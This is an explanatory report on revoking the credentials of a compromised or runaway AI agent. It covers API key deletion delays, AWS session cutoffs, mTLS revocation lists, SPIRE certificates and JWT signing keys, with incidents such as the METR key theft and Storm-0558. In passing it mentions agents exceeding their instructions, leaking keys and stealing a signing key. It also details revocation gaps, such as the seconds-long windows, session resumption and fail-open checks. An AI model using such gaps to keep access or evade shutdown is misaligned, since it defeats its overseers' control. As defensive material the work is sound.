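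GitHub offers two actions, revocation and deauthorisation. Revocation deletes the credential or makes it invalid everywhere. Deauthorisation removes the credential's permission to reach the company's resources through single sign-on, the company's central login, but the token still exists and may still open the user's personal repositories. Deauthorisation may be enough to protect the company's code, but it is not enough to contain an agent that had access to anything outside the company's control.

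Revoking credentials by type makes responders less reluctant to act, because they can revoke one kind of token without locking a developer out completely. But a token's type does not show which program was using it. An agent on a developer's laptop may have read both the developer's access tokens and SSH keys. Revoking only the tokens would leave the agent with the SSH keys and break any harmless scripts that relied on the tokens.

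### Cancelling temporary cloud sessions

Cloud platforms often give programs temporary credentials that last for one session. AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* shows how to end such a session early. An administrator attaches a rule to the identity that started the session. The rule denies every action made with session credentials issued before a chosen time.

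An AWS rule can deny permissions to all of an identity's sessions that began before a chosen time. If that time is 14:00, a session that began at 13:40 loses its permissions, and one that begins at 14:05 works normally. The rule works without altering the credentials because AWS checks the identity's permissions on every request. Legitimate programs that use the same identity also lose their older sessions and have to log in again. An intruder who can still log in as that identity can also start a new session, so responders have to revoke the login credential as well as the sessions.

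The new rule takes a moment to reach all of AWS's servers, and Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* puts the delay at a few seconds. An intruder with the right permissions could notice the change during the delay and reverse it. Sonrai sells cloud security products, but this risk does not depend on the exact length of the delay. Imposing the restriction from an account that the intruder cannot edit would avoid the risk.

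An intruder can exploit even a few seconds' delay in revoking a credential that can create others. Eduard Agavriloae, a security researcher, found that a deleted AWS access key could still create new credentials for about four seconds. Those credentials expire separately from the deleted key, so an intruder with a fast enough script could keep access for months.

Network failures can lengthen the delay. AWS designed its regional data centres to keep authenticating users when they lose contact with the central identity service, and long-term access keys can continue to work there indefinitely. This keeps customers' systems running during an outage, but a key deleted centrally in that time would probably still work in the isolated region until the connection returned.

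### How long a deleted Google key keeps working

The best published measurements of revocation delay are for Google. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) of the security company Aikido created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until Google had accepted none for several minutes. Leon repeated this ten times over two days.

The deleted keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. The share of requests accepted did not fall steadily. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another, presumably because the requests reached different servers. An intruder who kept sending five requests a second at a 5% success rate would get one through every four seconds on average.

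In five further trials, Leon sent requests from machines in three regions. The median success rate was 22% for requests from Asia, compared with about 49% for those from the United States and Europe. A responder who tests a deleted key from a single office could therefore get an unrepresentative result.

Other Google credentials stopped working much sooner after deletion. Newer-format keys for Gemini, Google's language model, lasted about a minute. Keys for service accounts, which are accounts for programs, lasted about five seconds. Leon argues from this that even a service of Google's size can avoid the long delay. That seems right, although outsiders can't tell how hard it would be to move the older keys to the faster system.

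Ten trials are too few to establish a maximum, and Leon notes that a higher rate of requests might have revealed a longer delay. He recommends assuming that deletion takes 30 minutes. Google first declined to fix the delay, calling it a known property of the system, but reopened the report as a top-priority bug on 22 May 2026. The delay may be shorter now.

### Disabling a key at the model provider

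An LLM API key is usually an agent's simplest credential to revoke because the same company issues and verifies it. Providers differ in whether an administrator can undo the revocation and in how much else it affects.

In 2025, OpenAI attached each key to a project, and an administrator could delete keys one at a time. Anthropic attached keys to workspaces, and an administrator could make a key inactive and later reactivate it. Leon did not test either company's keys, so a responder should not assume that they stop working immediately.

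Google's older API keys belong to a cloud project and may give access to several services, including Gemini, Maps and databases, so deleting one can break programs that don't use a language model. Google has been narrowing what these keys can access. According to a notice quoted in the Google forum thread *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, keys without restrictions were to lose access to Gemini on June 19, 2026. Google also lets users restore a deleted key, so deleting a key is closer to disabling it.

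Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, has two kinds of key. A long-term key has its own record, and an administrator can deactivate it, reset it to a new value or delete it. These steps require ordinary AWS credentials, so a thief who has only the Bedrock key cannot reactivate it. Deleting the key leaves behind the AWS user account that was created to own it, so responders have to remove that account separately.

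A short-term key comes from a login session, and AWS provides no command to delete it. Responders can end the session with the time-based rule described above, or they can deny the identity behind it the right to use Bedrock keys. The second method requires denying two permissions, because Bedrock accepts keys at two network addresses and AWS warns that denying one leaves the other open. A responder who denied and tested only the first address would see the key refused and might close the incident while the key still worked at the second.

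| Provider and key | How to stop it | What else it affects | Can it be undone? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Delete the key | Everything using that key | No | Not in Leon's tests |
| Anthropic (2025) | Make the key inactive | Everything using that key | Yes | Not in Leon's tests |
| Google, older API key | Delete the key | Any other Google services the key opens | Yes | About 8 to 23 minutes measured |
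| Google, newer Gemini key | Delete the key | Everything using that key | Not covered by Leon | About 1 minute measured |
| Bedrock, long-term | Deactivate, reset or delete the key | Everything using that key | Only deactivation | AWS states none |
| Bedrock, short-term | End the session, or deny key use at both addresses | Other sessions or keys of the same identity | Yes, by removing the rule | AWS states none |

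Sometimes the provider acts before the customer does. Okta, which sells login software, reports that some AI companies now detect stolen accounts, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards. This limits the bill, but a company that relies on AI agents may first learn of the theft when they all stop working.

### What happens to the agent

Most agents run on one company's machines and use a model hosted by another. The agent's software sends the model a description of the situation, receives a decision, carries it out and repeats the process. Revoking the LLM API key makes the next request fail, so the agent can no longer decide what to do. If the agent has exceeded its instructions with no attacker involved, revoking the key can stop it quickly, even when responders cannot reach the machine it runs on.

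However, the process is still running. A tool that the agent has already started can finish its work. Many developers also configure a second model provider in case the first has an outage, so the agent may continue with the second provider's key.

Revoking the LLM API key is much less effective against an attacker. Suppose the company disables the invoice agent's key at 14:00 and the provider refuses it by 14:01, as assumed in the example. An attacker with the copied certificate can still enter false invoices in the accounting system, because that doesn't require a language model. Someone who controls the container could also give the agent a different key so that it works again.

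### Keys from a gateway

Larger companies often send all their model requests through an LLM gateway. The gateway holds the provider's key and gives each agent its own key, which works only at the gateway. When a request arrives, the gateway checks the agent's key, replaces it with the provider's key and forwards the request.

Responders have to revoke the gateway's keys at the gateway, because the model provider has no record of them. A gateway administrator can cancel one agent's key without affecting the others, and a thief who copied that key cannot use it with the provider directly. If responders revoke the provider's key instead, every agent behind the gateway loses access to its model.

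This works only if the agent never had the provider's key. Companies that add a gateway later may leave the old key in the agent's configuration, where it still works and lets the agent bypass the gateway. The gateway is also an attractive target because it holds everyone's keys. When attackers compromised LiteLLM, a popular gateway, companies had to consider the provider keys as well as their agents' own keys (described in a later section).

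### Why shared keys make responders hesitate

Without a gateway, several agents often share one provider key. Suppose an invoice agent shares its key with an agent that answers customers. A responder who suspects the invoice agent is compromised has to choose between leaving a possibly stolen key active and cutting off customer service on a suspicion. The responder can give the customer-service agent a new key before disabling the old one, but a thief who has the old key can use it in the meantime.

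A shared key also makes misuse hard to detect. The provider's bill shows how much the key was used but not which agent used it, and a thief's requests look like everyone else's. HashiCorp describes a related problem with build systems that fetch secrets for many jobs. If one secret leaks, nobody can trace it to a particular job, so the company has to treat all of them as compromised.

Responders can estimate the cost of delaying revocation. In February 2026, a stolen Google key ran up about $82,000 in Gemini charges in two days for a team of three developers, as Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. If the account, which one of the developers posted on Reddit, is accurate, the charges averaged about $1,700 an hour. Many companies would lose less than that from an hour without an AI customer-service agent.

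### The theft of METR's model key

METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, lost control of a key for much longer. METR (2026) described the theft, which began in March 2026.

A researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from AWS. The server held an API key for METR's general account with a model developer, which gave access to public models. The researcher had put the agents' control page on the internet behind a Google login. An AI had written much of the page's code, and a flaw in that code silently disabled the login, leaving the page open to anyone for several days.

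METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked an agent for its API key, which the agent revealed, and added an SSH key to the server so they could return. Over about three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits. METR lost no money because the developer had given it the credits for free.

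That was also one reason nobody noticed. There was no bill to alarm anyone, and at the time METR could not set a spending limit on this kind of key. METR's staff were used to running very large tests and seeing unexplained errors about usage limits, many of which meant nothing. Their internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding those limits.

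Once METR realised that the extra usage did not come from its own tests, it traced the key to the researcher's server. It revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the server, kept a copy of its disk, and rotated every credential that had been on the server. It also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop and informed the model developer. METR and its security consultant, Calif, concluded that the attacker had obtained only the one API key.

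Stopping the server mattered because the attacker could otherwise have used the SSH key to log in and read any replacement API key. METR writes that it "rotated" the credentials, which ended the theft only if METR also disabled the old API key.

The attacker spent about $1,200 an hour on average. At that rate, even the longest delay Leon measured, 23 minutes, would have added less than $500 to the $600,000. For a key that only gives access to models, how long the theft goes unnoticed can matter far more than how long the provider takes to act on the revocation. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and begun monitoring its keys for unusual use.

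## How are mTLS certificates and signing keys revoked?

Verifiers check the invoice agent's mTLS certificate against a downloaded revocation list and its signatures against a stored public key. They do not contact the issuer about each request, so changing the issuer's records has no effect until the verifiers update their copies.

### The mTLS handshake

A certificate is a file containing an identity, a public key and an expiry date, with the signature of a certificate authority (CA). The CA is the issuer, and for an internal system like the invoice agent it is usually a server that the company runs itself. When the agent connects to the accounting system, the two go through a handshake:

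1. The accounting system sends its certificate, and the agent checks that it has reached the right system.
2. The accounting system asks for the agent's certificate, and the agent sends it.
3. The agent signs a record of the messages so far with its private key.
4. The accounting system checks that signature against the public key in the certificate. It also checks the CA's signature and the expiry date.
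5. Both sides encrypt the rest of the connection with keys they agreed on during the handshake.

Revocation does not alter the certificate, so a revoked one still passes every check in step 4. The verifier needs a separate check to detect revocation, and some products leave it to the customer to turn that check on. Mehra explains in *mTLS client certificate revocation vulnerability with TLS Session Resumption* that a client with a revoked certificate can still complete the handshake in Cloudflare's service. The customer has to add a firewall rule to block the client's requests after the handshake.

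### Revocation lists and OCSP

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file that lists the serial numbers of certificates the CA has revoked. To revoke the invoice agent's certificate, a responder finds its serial number in the CA's records, marks the certificate as revoked and has the CA publish a new list. Verifiers then download the list, usually on a timer.

A verifier can keep using an old revocation list after the new one is on disk, so checking that the file arrived does not confirm that a revocation has taken effect. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a system that shuts misbehaving devices out of a network by revoking their certificates. Its login server, FreeRADIUS, reads the revocation list into memory only when it starts. In lab tests, reloading the configuration did not refresh the list, and the server would still accept a revoked certificate until it was fully restarted.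 The system therefore restarts FreeRADIUS after every new list.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a verifier check the status of a single certificate, which can give a more current answer than a revocation list. But it adds a network request to the handshake and shows the CA which certificates are in use and where.

Public CAs, which issue certificates for websites, are abandoning OCSP. In August 2023, the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to make OCSP optional and revocation lists mandatory, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*. Let's Encrypt, a free CA, has put the address of a revocation list in its certificates instead of an OCSP address since 7 May 2025, according to its *Upcoming Features* page. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, planned to shut down its OCSP servers that August, according to *Ending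 OCSP Support in 2025*. Google's CA postponed its move away from OCSP to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Update* (2025).

A company that runs its own CA can still run an OCSP server for its agents' certificates. It should find out before an incident how each verifier checks for revocation, because a verifier that relies on OCSP may have no server to query if the certificate's CA has dropped OCSP.

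Public certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. Encryption Consulting reports that Let's Encrypt cut the lifetime of one type of certificate to 45 days on 13 May 2026, and Feisty Duck recommends six-day certificates for better security. When an agent is compromised, even six days is far too long to wait for a stolen certificate to expire.

### When the verifier cannot get an answer

A verifier that cannot reach the OCSP server or download a current revocation list has to accept or refuse the certificate without knowing whether it has been revoked. Engineers call accepting it "failing open" and refusing it "failing closed".

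Most OCSP software fails open, according to ISRG, meaning that it accepts a certificate when it can't reach the OCSP server. During an incident, an intruder who can block traffic between the verifier and that server can therefore make a revoked certificate work again. An ordinary network fault would have the same effect.

CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery service, fails closed by default, meaning it denies a connection when it cannot establish whether the client certificate is revoked. An OCSP outage therefore locks out every legitimate client too. AWS's *Certificate revocation* shows customers how to change this behavior with a short program. Failing closed is the better setting for a system that can move money, like the accounting system, because employees can enter urgent invoices by hand for an hour, while an intruder could use that hour to enter false ones.

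Revocation lists can fail open as well. Confluent, which hosts data-streaming services, used to refuse only certificates on the customer's list. If the customer had uploaded a list from the wrong CA, the agent's certificate could never appear on it, so it passed the check without warning. New configurations refuse a certificate if the list comes from a different CA. However, according to Confluent's documentation, configurations from before 5 June 2026 keep the old behaviour until the customer changes a setting and attaches the list again.

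### Connections that outlive revocation

A verifier that checks a certificate only during the handshake will not detect a later revocation. Most load balancers, which spread incoming connections across several servers, work this way, according to the load balancer vendor HAProxy. A thief who connects with a stolen certificate before the CA revokes it can therefore stay connected for as long as they like. With many vendors' products, the only remedy is to close every connection and make all clients reconnect.

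Cloudflare's firewall rules avoid this problem because they check the certificate's status on every request. If the CA revokes the certificate while a connection is open, the next request fails. But Mehra describes a bug that let some clients get around the rules through session resumption.

Session resumption lets a client that has connected before skip most of the handshake. The server gives the client an encrypted record of the session, and the client returns it when it reconnects. Cloudflare's software did not restore the client's certificate when it resumed a session, so the revocation check had no certificate to look up. In a demonstration with a revoked certificate, Cloudflare refused the client's first request but accepted the same request after the client resumed the session.

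Cloudflare found the bug in December 2022, and the revocation feature had existed since March 2021. Within a day, Cloudflare turned off session resumption for all mTLS connections. It restored session resumption a month later with a working revocation check. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug, but customers who tested a revoked certificate with a new connection would have seen it refused and could have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

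A resumed session can last much longer than a connection. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) notes that TLS limits a resumption record to seven days, but a server can keep extending the session by issuing a new record at each connection. After the first handshake, neither side has to check the certificate or its expiry date again. The paper is about dishonest web servers and the browsers that connect to them. In the invoice example, the accounting system issues the records, so the company can shorten their lifetime or turn resumption off.

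### How long a revoked certificate can still work

The earlier limit of min(*L*, *c*) minutes covers only new checks. An intruder can open a connection in the last of those minutes and keep it for as long as the verifier allows. Let *L* be the certificate's remaining lifetime, *R* the interval at which the verifier refreshes its revocation list, and *A* the maximum age of a connection. If the verifier does not check for revocation, access can continue for up to

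*L* + *A*.

If the verifier uses a revocation list, and *R* is shorter than *L*, the longest possible access after revocation is

*R* + *A*.

In the invoice example, *L* is 24 hours, *R* is 30 minutes and *A* is 60 minutes. The worst case is 25 hours without revocation checks and 90 minutes with the list. If the accounting system downloads a list just before the CA revokes the certificate at 14:00, the intruder can connect again just before the next download at 14:30 and stay until 15:30.

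| Accounting system's behaviour | Latest end of access if the CA revokes the certificate at 14:00 |
|---|---|
| No revocation checks | 15:00 the next day |
| Refreshes its list every 30 minutes | 15:30 |
| Refreshes its list every 30 minutes and then closes connections that used revoked certificates | 14:30 |
| Refreshes its list but sets no maximum connection age | No limit |

The list reduces the delay from 25 hours to 90 minutes, most of which comes from the open connection. Refreshing the list every five minutes would still leave 65 minutes of access. Responders who can log in to the accounting system should install the new list by hand, make the software load it and close all connections that used the certificate.

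Both formulas depend on how the company measures their inputs. If the CA publishes a new list only every four hours, *R* has to include those four hours as well as the download interval. If FreeRADIUS isn't restarted automatically, *R* is the time until its next restart. If the accounting system lets clients resume sessions without another check, *A* has to include the resumed sessions and may have no limit. The company should test these settings in advance, because few teams will work them out correctly during an incident.

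### Short-lived certificates with SPIFFE and SPIRE

Another approach is to shorten *L* so that revocation matters less. SPIFFE is a set of standards for giving identities to programs, and SPIRE is software that implements them. SPIRE gives each program a certificate that lasts one hour by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, and it replaces the certificate automatically.

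SPIRE has a central server and a small program on every machine. SPIFFE calls the small program an "agent", but it contains no language model, so "node service" is a clearer name here. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how the invoice agent would get its certificate:

1. An administrator creates a registration entry on the server. The entry gives an identity, such as "invoice agent", and the properties a program must have to receive it, such as a particular Unix user ID or Kubernetes service account.
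2. The node service proves to the server which machine it is running on, for example with an identity document from the cloud provider. The server gives the node service its own certificate and the registration entries for that machine.
3. The node service requests certificates for those entries, and the server signs them.
4. The invoice agent asks the node service for its identity. The node service looks up the process in the operating system, compares its properties with the entries and hands over the matching certificate.

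The agent needs no stored password, so there is no secret ID to steal. But under the SPIFFE standard, the node service sends the program an unencrypted private key along with the certificate. An intruder who controls the process can copy both to another machine.

Stopping the container does not delete the registration entry. If the orchestrator starts a replacement with the same properties, the node service will issue it a new certificate. An intruder who can still run programs in the container can also keep requesting new certificates. Responders therefore have to delete the entry and any others that the agent's process matches. Microsoft's *SPIRE Operations*, a guide to running SPIRE for AI agents, includes a command that deletes every entry on the server. The command is meant for a clean reinstallation, and using it during an incident would stop certificate renewals for every program in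 the company.

The node service checks with the server every five seconds by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, so it should detect the deletion quickly. If its checks fail, it may wait up to four minutes before trying again. Under the standard, a program that loses its identity should stop using the old certificate, but nothing forces an intruder's program to stop.

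SPIRE replaces a certificate halfway through its life, so a copy of the current one has between 30 and 60 minutes left. If responders delete the entry at 14:00, just after the intruder copied a new certificate, the intruder can open connections until 15:00, and the last of them can continue until 16:00. This two-hour worst case is longer than the 90 minutes that the revocation list allows in the example, but every verifier already checks the expiry date, so the company does not have to get a list to each one.

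A company can combine short-lived certificates with revocation lists. Teleport's *Workload Identity Revocations* describes such lists for SPIFFE certificates, for cases where even an hour is too long to wait for a certificate to expire. However, the programs that receive the certificates must explicitly support the lists, and that support is limited in some environments.

If responders revoke a certificate but leave the login used to obtain it in place, the intruder can get another. Ditto, which makes software for synchronising databases, warns customers that if their login server still approves a revoked device, the device will receive a new certificate that the revocation does not cover and regain access.

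If the intruder controls the whole machine, deleting the invoice agent's entry is not enough either, because the node service can use its own certificate to request certificates for every program registered there. The documentation on pkg.go.dev describes separate SPIRE commands for deleting and banning a node service. A deleted node service can return by proving its machine's identity again, but a banned one cannot. Deleting a banned node service lifts the ban, so a responder who bans a compromised machine and later deletes its record to tidy up will let it back in.

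### Why a stolen signing key is different

The payment services accept JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format for self-contained signed tokens. Each one contains the holder's identity, the service the token is for and an expiry date.

An intruder who copies a JWT can use it until it expires but cannot change it without breaking the signature. With the signing key, the intruder can create new tokens in other names and with later expiry dates, and the payment services cannot determine who used the key.

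Revoking individual tokens therefore achieves little. Some verifiers keep a blocklist of the unique numbers that many JWTs carry. This works against a copied token, but a thief with the signing key can choose a new number for each token. Disabling the invoice agent's account doesn't help, because the thief can sign tokens under another name. Waiting for the tokens to expire doesn't help either, because the thief sets the expiry time. The company has to make every verifier stop trusting the key, as OpenAI needed to do with the Artifactory key that its agents stole in July 2026.

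Revocation lists have the same weakness if someone steals a CA's private key. The list contains serial numbers of certificates that the CA knows it issued, and the thief can create a certificate with a different number, so responders have to remove the CA from the verifiers' lists of trusted authorities. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) argues that SPIRE's CA keys are disposable because they last days instead of years. A short life limits how long a stolen CA key is useful, but with SPIRE's default of 24 hours, a thief could still impersonate any program in the company for most of a day unless someone withdrew the key sooner.

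### Removing the public key from every verifier

An issuer usually publishes its public keys as a key set, a file at a fixed web address. Each key has an ID, and each JWT names the ID of the key that signed it. Verifiers download the key set and store it, which saves them a network request for every token. To withdraw the invoice company's signing key, responders would:

1. Create a new signing key somewhere the intruder cannot reach, and start signing with it.
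2. Publish a key set that contains the new public key and not the old one.
3. Make each payment service discard its stored key set and download the new one.
4. Search for verifiers that do not use the published key set, such as a service with the old public key written into its configuration.
5. Replace the legitimate tokens that have stopped working.

If the company skips step 3, a payment service may accept forged tokens for up to 15 minutes (the caching time assumed in the example) after the new key set is published. A service with the old key in its configuration file will accept forged tokens until someone edits the file. Responders also have to cancel any sessions or scheduled payments that the intruder obtained with forged tokens.

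Testing with a new token can mislead responders into thinking the old key has been revoked. Many JWT libraries download the key set again when they receive a token with an unfamiliar key ID, so tokens signed with the new key can work at once. A forged token carries the old key's ID, which the library already has, so it doesn't trigger a download. If the new key was already in the stored set, as after a planned rotation, new tokens work without a download and the old key remains trusted. Responders should test with a token signed by the old key and confirm that every payment service refuses it.

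SPIFFE's standard removes some of this delay. The node service keeps a connection open to each program that verifies tokens and sends it the complete key set whenever something changes. If a company's keys are missing from an update, the verifier should discard its copy of them. Programs can also have the node service check the token. Verifiers in another organisation take longer to catch up because its SPIRE server downloads the keys at intervals, and the default suggested interval is five minutes.

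Removing the key also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it. If the invoice company uses one signing key for 40 programs, all 40 lose access to the payment services until they get new tokens. SPIRE's JWTs last five minutes by default, so programs that use them already request tokens often, and most should recover quickly. A company that issues 30-day tokens may have programs that need an administrator's help to get new ones.

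### Planned rotation and emergency withdrawal

Planned rotation avoids the interruption by letting the old and new keys overlap. In NVIDIA's *Per-Org JWT Signing Key Rotation*, each organisation has room for two signing keys. The issuer signs new tokens with one, while the other's public key stays in the key set for a configurable time. During the overlap, verifiers must accept tokens signed with either key.

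*Runbook Signing Key Rotation*, from SPIRL, a vendor of SPIFFE-based software, divides a planned rotation into five steps: prepare, activate, taint, wait and remove. The operator creates a new key, starts signing with it and then marks the old key as tainted, which causes node services to replace certificates signed with the old key ahead of schedule. Once the replacements have spread, the operator removes the old key. A proposed test for SPIRE on GitHub uses almost the same sequence.

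Tainting a key does not stop verifiers from accepting it. This helps in a planned rotation, because programs can use their old certificates until new ones arrive, but it also lets anyone who has stolen the key keep using it. SPIRL's *Signing Key Rotation* explains that verification fails only after the key is removed, and advises operators to allow enough time before removing it. It also warns that older node services ignore the taint, and that tainting does not speed up the replacement of JWTs, which are replaced as they approach expiry.

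In an emergency, the company should remove the old signing key without waiting. Suppose the invoice company normally lets two signing keys overlap for 24 hours. If it does this at 14:00, the thief can forge payment tokens until 14:00 the next day, and for up to 15 minutes more at services with a stored key set. If it removes the old key immediately, the thief has at most those 15 minutes. Legitimate programs will fail in the meantime, but that is clearly better than leaving a thief with access to payments. The decision is harder when responders only suspect a theft. A company that has practised emergency withdrawal will know what breaks and how long it takes to fix, so it can act on weaker evidence.

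### Storm-0558

The best-known theft of a signing key happened at Microsoft. In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began forging login tokens with the stolen key. The key was for consumer accounts, but an error in Microsoft's token checks made its business email service accept it too. The group read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the theft. The victims included the US commerce secretary.

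The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. The board found that Microsoft had been rotating these keys by hand and stopped in 2021 after a rotation caused a major outage. It had no automatic system to replace them and no alert for keys that were too old. Fear of another outage was understandable, but stopping rotation meant that verifiers still trusted a seven-year-old key.

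The US State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes in June and told Microsoft. By Microsoft's account, it blocked tokens signed with the stolen key in its web email service on 27 June and finished replacing the key on 29 June. On 3 July it blocked the key for affected consumer customers to stop the use of existing tokens. The first and last blocks were six days apart, even though Microsoft was both issuer and verifier. A company could easily take longer if several other organisations run its verifiers.

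Microsoft corrected the error in its token checks, revoked the other consumer signing keys that were valid at the time, and gave more customers free access to the kind of detailed logs that the State Department had paid for and used to spot the intrusion. In September 2024, it reported that hardware security modules now generated, stored and automatically rotated its login signing keys, which makes a key harder to copy and shortens its life. But the board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, so nobody can say whether these changes would have prevented the theft.

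### OpenAI's macOS signing certificate

Software companies also use signing keys to prove that an app comes from them. The operating system on each user's computer checks the signature, so revoking the key can stop apps that people have already installed from working.

OpenAI faced this problem in May 2026, after attackers put malware into TanStack, a widely used collection of open-source packages. On 13 May, OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had reached two employees' computers. From there it got into some of OpenAI's internal code repositories and stole a limited amount of credential material. The repositories contained signing certificates for the company's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used the certificates to sign malware.

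OpenAI isolated the affected computers, ended user sessions and rotated all credentials in the repositories. It also began signing its apps with new certificates. It gave macOS users 30 days to update their apps, until 12 June, when it planned to revoke the old certificate fully. Windows and iOS users did not need to do anything.

OpenAI said it did not revoke the certificate at once because doing so could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI apps signed with it. It gave people a month to update so that most of them could switch to newly signed versions through the apps' normal update function. OpenAI warned that older versions might stop working after the deadline.

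A company should usually avoid this kind of overlap after a theft, but here macOS makes a second check besides the signature. Apple has to approve an app from outside its store, in a process called notarisation, before the app will open normally. OpenAI worked with platform providers to block new notarisations that used the old certificate. An attacker could still sign a fake ChatGPT app with the stolen key, but macOS would refuse to open it by default because it lacked Apple's approval. OpenAI also reviewed past notarisations and found nothing unexpected, which matters because a fake app approved before the block would have passed both checks.

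The remaining risk was that someone might persuade a user to override the warning and open a fake app. OpenAI said it was watching for misuse and would revoke the certificate sooner if it found any. With notarisation blocked, the 30-day delay seems reasonable, although the evidence that nobody had misused the certificate comes only from OpenAI. The invoice company could not justify a similar delay for its token-signing key, because its payment services check only the signature and the token's contents, and approve the payment if both look right.

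OpenAI had already faced a certificate problem in April, when it asked Mac users to update their apps after another supply chain attack, according to OECD's *OpenAI Issues Urgent Security Update for Mac Apps After Supply Chain Attack* (2026). It then began introducing stricter controls on newly published packages, but the two computers infected in May did not have them yet.

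## In what order should responders stop the process and revoke its credentials?

Responders have to revoke the invoice agent's four credentials separately, and the revocations take effect at different speeds. The model provider refuses a disabled LLM API key within a minute, but the accounting system may keep using an old revocation list for half an hour. Until the last credential stops working, an intruder can use it to do damage or to obtain replacements for the others. The intruder's remaining access therefore depends on which credentials responders revoke first and on what happens to the process in the meantime.

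### Why revocation cannot be atomic

An operation is atomic if it happens completely or not at all, and no one can observe it partly done. For example, when money moves between two accounts at the same bank, the bank's database debits one and credits the other in a single transaction. If revocation were atomic, every verifier would stop accepting all of the agent's credentials at the same moment.

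The bank can do this because one database holds both accounts. Separate databases can do something similar with a two-phase commit, in which a coordinator tells each database to prepare the change and gives the final order only after all of them have confirmed that they will carry it out. The revocation interfaces described so far have no preparation step. RFC 7009, for example, lets a client request that a token be revoked, but not that the server prepare the revocation and wait until three other companies are ready. Even a shared transaction among issuers would not be enough, because the payment services would keep using their stored copy of the signing key for up to 15 minutes.

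Atomicity would also require responders to revoke nothing if any one revocation failed, which they would not want. If the model provider were unreachable at 14:00, an atomic procedure would have to leave the secret ID valid as well. Revoking three of the four credentials is better than revoking none, though it is dangerous if responders then treat the work as finished.

What responders can do is shorten the gap and put the steps in a sensible order. Suppose an issuing credential A can create credentials of type B. Responders revoke A at time *t*A, and it stops working everywhere after a further delay *d*A. To catch every B, they have to search for them at a time *t*B that satisfies

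*t*B ≥ *t*A + *d*A.

The deleted AWS key could still create credentials for about four seconds, so a script that deletes the key and lists its derived credentials one second later can miss a credential created in the third second.

### Four ways to come close

If all of an agent's calls pass through one gateway, responders can block them with one change there, without waiting for any issuer. This is the closest most companies can get to atomic revocation. It won't stop the outside machine with the copied certificate unless the accounting system accepts connections only from the gateway. If the gateway runs on several servers, the block also takes time to reach them all, and responders need evidence that each server enforced it, which a later section covers. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI says its Control Room, which authorises each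 research job's requests to the company's models, cuts off further model output within 35 seconds of a stop order, although the job's process may keep running.

Responders can also have the issuers stop creating new credentials for the agent. Its existing credentials still work, but responders then have a fixed list to work through, apart from any credentials an intruder can make without an issuer. This step rarely breaks anything immediately, since legitimate programs keep the credentials they already have.

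Responders can revoke an agent's credentials without listing them if each credential carries a generation number. The issuer writes the number into every credential it gives the agent, and each verifier stores the lowest number it will accept. If the agent's credentials carry the number 7, responders raise the minimum to 8. Every verifier that has received the new minimum then refuses generation 7 credentials, including copies that nobody knew about. The AWS rule against sessions that began before a chosen time works in much the same way, but uses the start time instead of a generation number. The minimum has to survive restarts, because a verifier that restored old settings from a backup would accept generation 7 again.

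Finally, some revocation requests will time out, leaving responders unsure whether the issuer received them. Responders should repeat a timed-out request until the issuer confirms it. Repeating an RFC 7009 request does no harm, even if the token is already invalid. The program that sends the requests should save each one to disk first, so that it can resume after a crash, and it should run on a machine the agent cannot reach.

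### Zhu and Wang's shutdown protocol

Zhu and Wang's September 2026 protocol combines several of these methods for an agent whose work has spread across multiple services. It is meant to prove that the agent's authority can no longer cause anything new, a condition they call quiescence.

The protocol starts from a "root", the original grant behind the agent's authority. For the invoice agent, this might be the finance director's approval for it to process supplier invoices. A ledger records each root with a generation number, which Zhu and Wang call an epoch. Shutting down the invoice agent would take six steps:

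1. **Root cut.** In one transaction, the ledger retires generation 7 and moves to generation 8. It also fixes the list of services that the agent's work could have reached and the list of messages already on their way between them. Nobody can obtain new authority under generation 7 after this.
2. **Dependent work.** The protocol identifies every task, credential, queued message and timer that relies on generation 7.
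3. **Barriers.** At each provider, connector software checks that the cut is genuine and writes a barrier into the same log in which the provider records the actions it accepts. The provider rejects any generation-7 action that comes after the barrier. If it accepted one earlier, it has to issue a receipt.
4. **Work in transit.** Every message between services has its own ID and must end in exactly one recorded way: a known task accepts it, a barrier refuses it, or it expires.
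5. **Reports.** Each provider signs a report of its barrier, remaining tasks, receipts and messages.
6. **Verdict.** A verifier checks that the reports are complete and consistent, and combines them.

The root cut is atomic only inside the ledger. A payment service that has not yet installed its barrier can still accept an action under generation 7, perhaps a minute after the cut. The protocol allows this as long as the action comes before the barrier in the service's log. Each provider determines the order from its own log, so the protocol never has to compare two companies' clocks.

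Step 2 is more complicated when several people share a worker program. Suppose the worker is handling a job for the invoice agent, but the purchasing department's approval would be enough to authorise the same job. The worker may continue only if a new decision moves the job to the purchasing department's authority, with the same operation and no wider permissions. Without that decision, the invoice agent's job could continue under someone else's name. If the job needed both approvals, losing either one ends it.

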